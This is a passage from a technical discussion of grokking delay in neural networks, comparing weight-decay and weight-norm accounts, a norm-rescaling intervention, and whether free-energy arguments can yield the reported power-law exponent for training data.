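where μ is the momentum. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.001 and ω = 1, this is 100 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also derive a delay proportional to 1/(ηω). The second tested this on transformers trained with AdamW and found that the decay was exponential, as predicted, but about a quarter as fast as for plain gradient descent.

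Kim's account overlaps with singular learning theory because the directions that leave the training predictions unchanged are also degenerate directions of the training loss. The network can move along these directions at a speed set by weight decay, but a free-energy gap contains no learning rate.

None of these laws covers every case. Kataria's exponents for learning rate and weight decay are well short of −1. In Cullen and colleagues' main experiment, ηω is 10⁻⁹, so over about 900,000 steps weight decay would shrink the weights by about 0.1%, or 1% with a momentum of 0.9, yet the networks still grokked. An adaptive optimizer that adds the penalty to the gradient could shrink the weights faster, but otherwise something other than weight decay must have determined when they grokked.

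The best evidence that weight norm affects timing comes from an intervention. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the norm at which freely trained networks grokked on modular addition, then rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks grokked at every ρ tested between 0.85 and 1.15, and the time to grok was proportional to about e^(7.5ρ), so a 10% higher norm roughly doubled it. Layer normalization, which weakens the link between the size of the weights and the network's output, changed the effect.

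This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between networks. But the norm doesn't explain the effect of the amount of training data. For p = 59, freely trained networks grokked at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set contained 30% or 65% of the table.

### Whether free energy can give the exponent for data

Kataria offers no derivation of the exponent −2.04. The free-energy formula can at least produce a power law. Suppose both solutions have the same training loss, and the logarithm of the delay falls by b for each unit of free-energy drop. The drop is (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n, so

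delay ∝ n^(−b(λ_mem − λ_gen))

For a fixed table, n is proportional to D, so this has the same form as Kataria's law. To match it, b(λ_mem − λ_gen) has to be 2.04. With b = 1, the two coefficients would differ by about 2. The hackathon's estimates at p = 23 differ by 239, or about 120 if they are values of 2λ. To fit those estimates, b would have to be 0.0085 or 0.017, and neither value follows from the theory.

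With b fixed, the exponent should also depend on the size of the table. The gap is 0.8p² − 8p under the hackathon's formulas. If they hold for larger primes, which nobody has checked, the gap is nearly 40% larger at p = 113 than at p = 97. An exponent of −2.12 for the smaller table would then become about −2.9 for the larger one, but Kataria found −1.95. The results show no sign of the predicted increase in magnitude, although the two tables use different operations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

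The fit gets worse if the complexity of the memorizing solution grows with the data. The drop in free energy is then (n − 8p) log n, and the delay no longer follows a power law. For addition modulo 113, the local exponent would be about 3.7 times as large at 97% of the table as at 30%, so extra data would have the most effect when the training set was already large.

Power and colleagues' results suggest the reverse. With 25–30% of the table as training data, they found that the time rose 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed, which corresponds to a local exponent of about −10. By Kataria's formula, cutting the data from 97% to 30% of the table multiplies the time by 11. At the rate Power and colleagues measured, removing six or seven percentage points would have the same effect. The two studies used different tasks and architectures, but a delay that grows steeply near the smallest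 workable dataset would explain both results better than a single power law.

The exponent for D varies even within Kataria's sweep. Letting the settings interact raises the regression's R² to 0.82, and one of the largest terms combines training fraction and learning rate. If the logarithms are natural, that term alone changes the exponent by about 1.7 between the lowest and highest learning rates, and data matters more when the learning rate is low. The figure of −2.04 is therefore an average over the settings in the sweep. A theory of the delay would have to explain why the effect of data depends on the learning rate.
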